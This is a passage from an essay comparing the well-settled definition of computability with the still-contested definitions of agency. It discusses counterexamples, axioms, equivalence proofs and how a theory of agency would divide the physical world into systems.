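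Vanessa Kosoy replied that biologists do study fitness mathematically and have a good definition of it, based on an organism's expected number of descendants. She also distinguished a general theory from its instances. Nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa, but a fairly simple theory of planets might cover which coastlines are possible. As with fitness, a concept can have a short definition even when applying it to a real case is extremely complicated. The halting function, for example, has a short definition, but no machine can compute it. If agency is like fitness, that would be a reason to doubt that we could easily recognise agents, and a weaker reason to doubt that "agent" has a definition.

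In a comment on Altair's essay, Ngo writes that he has changed his position dramatically and now holds something very close to the realism he had criticised. He thinks people should treat sociology, ethics and related subjects much more as they treat physics, and he calls game theory a central part of the study of intelligent agency. The comment gives no detailed argument, so it is little more than evidence that one careful critic changed his mind.

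### Computability and agency on five points

| | Computability | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed informal concept | The effective method, based on the work of human clerks | None; the main candidates disagree about bacteria and language models |
| Equivalence proofs | All the main definitions cover the same functions | Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem relates preferences to utilities; no proof relates the definitions in the table of test cases |
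| Resistance to counterexamples | No counterexample known since 1936, and diagonalization doesn't produce one | Every definition has cases that many people would classify differently |
| Axioms | Sieg's, and those of Dershowitz and Gurevich, each with a theorem | Axioms for preferences; for agents, only informal conditions |
| Physical claim | A separate thesis, which can fail without affecting the original one | Part of the definition, since agents are physical systems |

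To refute the Church–Turing thesis, someone would have to produce a method, and other people could check its instructions one by one. A counterexample to a definition of agency, by contrast, is usually a system that meets the definition but doesn't seem to us to be an agent, or the reverse. A defender of the definition can always accept the surprising result, as Floridi and Sanders accept a wide class of agents. A definition of agency can therefore last a long time without this being much evidence for it.

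Diagonalization can show that a definition of "calculable" is too narrow. The trivial utility function can similarly show that a definition of agency is too broad, but nobody has a general procedure for finding agents that a narrow definition misses.

Altair's model for the axioms is Claude Shannon, who derived his measure of information from a few intuitive conditions and so persuaded people to adopt it. Altair hopes that an equally intuitive criterion of robust success will imply one particular structure. The axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern can't imply such a structure, because they constrain what a system prefers but not what it does or how it works. The three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues are about the right things, but they contain terms such as "norm" that still need an exact meaning. Dershowitz and Gurevich had an easier task because people already agreed, at least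 roughly, on what an algorithm does in one step.

The deepest difference between computability and agency may lie in the claim about physical systems. Logicians could define computability for functions and leave others to ask what magnets and black holes can compute. A purely formal definition of agency would apply to policies, and every physical system has a policy once someone has chosen its inputs and outputs. So a thesis about agency has to include a rule for dividing the world into systems from the start. Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose choosing the division that maximises meaningful information, but this rule selects for systems that use information to survive. Someone interested in planning would want a different rule, which might identify different agents in the same place.
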